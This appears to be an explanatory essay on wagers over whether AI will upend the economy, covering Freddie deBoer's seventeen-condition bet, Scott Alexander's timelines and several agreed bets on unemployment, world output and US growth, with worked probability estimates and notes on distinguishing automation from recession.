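This is roughly the chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by the end of 2030, though it leaves out some fast scenarios, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a one-year gap. DeBoer's deadline falls almost two years earlier, so on Alexander's figures the chance of upheaval on that scale by the deadline is only a few percent. Alexander's refusal of an even-money bet for 2029 was therefore consistent with his stated beliefs.

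Alexander also wrote that he had not changed his mind since "AI 2027", and quoted himself from the time giving only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario. DeBoer's charge therefore does not fit him. It would be fairer to complain that the scenario carried his name and had a date in its title, while his doubts about the date appeared elsewhere.

In his own counteroffer, he seems to have offered an even-money bet on something he thought unlikely. His June figures imply a roughly 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2036. AGI by 2027 would leave eight years for diffusion, which he thinks would be enough a little under half the time. AGI between 2028 and 2034 would leave about four and a half years on average, which might be enough a third of the time.

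But the two men would have had to redraw most of the limits to extend "the same bet" to ten years. Over ten years, GDP would pass deBoer's upper limit if it grew by just over 3% a year. The S&P 500 rose by more than 225% between February 2016 and February 2026, so deBoer would have lost a ten-year version that ended on the day he made his offer.

Alexander's timelines may already be out of date. He wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. In November, Lifland and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, above the 25% that Alexander gave for a slightly easier target.

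The June list also shows why an ordinary economy would do little to reassure him. He expects AI to go from doing most knowledge work to outclassing the top human geniuses in about four years, less than half his median estimate of how long diffusion will take. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI finishes spreading through offices. His single most likely scenario has AGI in 2031, AI doing more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP rising sharply around 2040.

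### The chance that all seventeen hold

DeBoer needed every condition to hold, so the important figure is their joint probability. Suppose each has a 90% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all 17 hold is

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they hold together or fail together, it is 90%. The true figure could lie anywhere between these, and the choice decides who has the better side of an even-money bet.

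The economic conditions are strongly correlated, so if one fails, others probably will too. A depression would raise unemployment and lower stock prices and GDP, while explosive AI growth would exceed several of the upper limits at once.

The market prices also set an upper limit, since the chance that all 17 conditions hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, the clause about occupational categories, which traders priced at 71%. Multiplying the 17 prices, as if the conditions were independent, gives about 8%. In the market for the bet as a whole, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance, so they were treating the conditions as closely linked.

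Neither market is a precise guide. Someone who buys a near-certainty at 90% earns only 11% over three years, so traders have little incentive to push the price up to 99%. One trader thought that no condition except the one about occupations had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. On that view, there would be about a 98% chance that the other 16 all hold, and the outcome of deBoer's bet would depend almost entirely on the occupations condition.

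### The clause about occupations

In that clause, deBoer wrote that no "BLS occupational category" will lose half its jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 22 broad civilian groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. Traders disagreed about whether he meant the groups or the occupations.

If he meant the broad groups, the condition is very safe. The largest change the bureau expects between 2024 and 2034 is a 12.4% rise in healthcare support. But its forecasts can miss badly. In 2014 it expected the same group to grow by 23% in ten years, and the group grew by 88%. Part of that rise came from moving personal care aides into healthcare support in the official classification. A similar change could cut another group in half without anyone losing a job.

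The detailed occupations are far riskier for deBoer. Suppose each of 830 occupations has a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs in three years, for any reason. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999⁸³⁰ ≈ 56%.

One trader named interpreters and translators as an obvious candidate for the occupation that could make deBoer lose his bet that the economy would stay normal. They number in the tens of thousands, in a workforce of more than 160 million, so deBoer could lose because of a change that most Americans would never notice.

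The other 16 conditions could mislead in the opposite direction. If by 2029 AI had pushed unemployment to 15% and eliminated a third of the jobs in professional and business services, while GDP had grown by 5%, output per worker would be up by about 18%, just inside the productivity limit. DeBoer would win the bet despite the worst job market since the 1930s. A trader who made a similar argument about very fast growth called the wager self-defeating and refused to bet on it.

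The conditions also don't specify a cause. A war, a pandemic or a financial crash could break them even if AI played no part, though it would have to be extraordinary given these limits.

### Three bets with agreed terms

Other pairs have agreed on terms, each using one or two measures instead of 17. In each bet, the side that expects upheaval asked for odds in its favor.

| Bettors | Upheaval side wins if | Stakes | Upheaval side breaks even at |
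|---|---|---|---|
| David Manheim against Vasco Grilo | US unemployment averages above 8% in 2027 | $1,000 against $2,000 | 33% |
| Holden Karnofsky against Bryan Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | US output per person grows by 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |

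**Unemployment in 2027.** *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) gives the terms of a bet that Grilo and Manheim agreed on 19 May 2025. Grilo, who mostly thinks about AI as a normal technology, needs at least a two-thirds chance of winning. The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice in January 2028.

The result will not isolate the effect of AI, and Manheim did not intend it to. He made the bet partly because of shorter AI timelines and partly because he was pessimistic about economic policy under President Trump. He thought unemployment could rise if AI companies kept succeeding, because they would displace workers, or if they failed, because the stock market would crash. He also regarded the bet as a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him in a bad economy.

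Unemployment has averaged more than 8% in eight of the years since 1948: 1975, 1982, 1983, 2009 to 2012, and 2020. AI played no part in any of them. In 2025 the rate stayed between 4% and 5%. It could rise quickly, as it did when the average went from 4.6% in 2007 to 9.3% in 2009, but the rise would have to begin early. If the rate climbed steadily from 5% in January 2027 to 10% in December, it would average only 7.5%, and Grilo would win.

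Manheim said he considered the odds close to fair and was betting mainly to put his views on record. Dan Keys, a reader, objected that people learn more from a bet when both sides expect to make a good profit. Thomas Kwa, another reader, favored Grilo's side for 2027 but thought 2029 might be different. Grilo offered him the same terms for 2029 at five times the stakes, but Kwa declined.

Kwa also gave more than a 25% chance that world energy use would jump by 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo suggested $12,000 against $4,000, which breaks even at a probability of exactly 25%. Kwa thought the bet was in his favor but declined because financial markets would probably give better odds on something so unlikely.

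The bettors had not planned for missing data. When a reader asked about it, Manheim suggested appointing an arbiter or calling off the bet if the government stopped reporting for political reasons. About a month later, a government shutdown prevented the bureau from conducting the household survey for October 2025, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for that month.

**World output by 2044.** Caplan has a bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy. Caplan owes him $5,000, adjusted for inflation, if world output in any year up to 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. The bet covers both outcomes because Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but cannot decide whether for better or worse. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. At 3%, closer to the recent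 pace, output would grow by about 80%.

Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every previous 20-year period in history. A reader of Bet On It put his chance of winning at about 10%, much of it from the risk of war. Karnofsky would win the same $5,000 from a halving caused by war as from an AI boom, although the halving would not be evidence about AI.

Caplan himself judges whether it is "plausible" that output passed either limit, and he must try to count production that official statistics leave out, such as factories that AIs run in space for their own purposes. This protects Karnofsky from losing on a technicality, but he has to trust his opponent to judge fairly. If either man dies, the payment is canceled, but a backup judge will still name a winner.

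**US growth by 2033.** The largest of the three wagers took two days to negotiate on X in August 2026. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics. Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which are the most carefully drafted in these exchanges.

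The measure is real GDP per person, which the government publishes every quarter. MacAskill's side wins if any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Moll proposed the comparison with the earlier peak, which excludes recoveries. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 a year later, it would be almost 16% above the bottom but only 4% above the peak. MacAskill added that only humans count as people, because his side might lose if statisticians began to include AIs in the population.

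Under the terms, if an early release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate to allow for rounding errors. Nobody has put money aside, so the bettors are relying on each other's reputations. They will adjust the sums for inflation.

Growth has never reached 15% in the quarterly figures, which begin in 1947, and the economy last grew about that fast during the Second World War. A 20% chance by the end of 2033 works out to a chance of about 3% a year. Moll and Ho would also win if GDP took off around 2040, as in Alexander's favored scenario.

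A win for MacAskill's side would be much more informative than a loss. Suppose an onlooker thinks two theories are equally likely, one under which such growth has a 40% chance of happening by 2033 and one under which it has a 5% chance. If the growth happens, the first theory's probability rises from 50% to 89%, but if it doesn't, the second theory's probability rises from 50% to only 61%.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a fourth bet, which is nearly over. Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. This time the critic of AI was the one expecting upheaval. Remmelt wins if at least two of these three things happen: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. OpenAI was already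 earning about $20 billion a year by late 2025, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost. As with deBoer's conditions, the limits were so wide that share prices could have halved without counting as a crash.

### How to tell AI from a recession

Alexander's June list prompted readers of Astral Codex Ten to propose their own bets. One reader argued that if AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, employment in knowledge work should have the same chance of collapsing by the end of that year, and offered three-to-one odds. Others replied that contracts, budgets and cautious managers could still delay the adoption of a system that works in a laboratory.

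Jobs might survive even after companies adopt AI. If AI takes over 90% of the work in a profession and the profession's total output grows tenfold, the remaining 10% is as much human work as there was before. One person in the discussion said that AI already writes more than 90% of code and that the market for programmers has barely changed.

In that case output would soar while employment held steady, so MacAskill's measure might show the change but Manheim's would not. If AI replaced workers without making the economy grow much faster, only the unemployment rate would show it. DeBoer was right to include both kinds of measure, even if he set the limits too wide.

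Another reader suggested looking for unemployment and productivity rising together, to distinguish automation from an ordinary recession. But American productivity also rose in the recessions of 2009 and 2020 while unemployment rose sharply, because companies laid people off faster than their output fell.

The same reader named a better sign, which is output that recovers while unemployment stays high. But this sign takes time to interpret, because unemployment can stay high for years after a recession ends. The US economy began growing again in mid-2009, and unemployment still averaged more than 8% in 2012.
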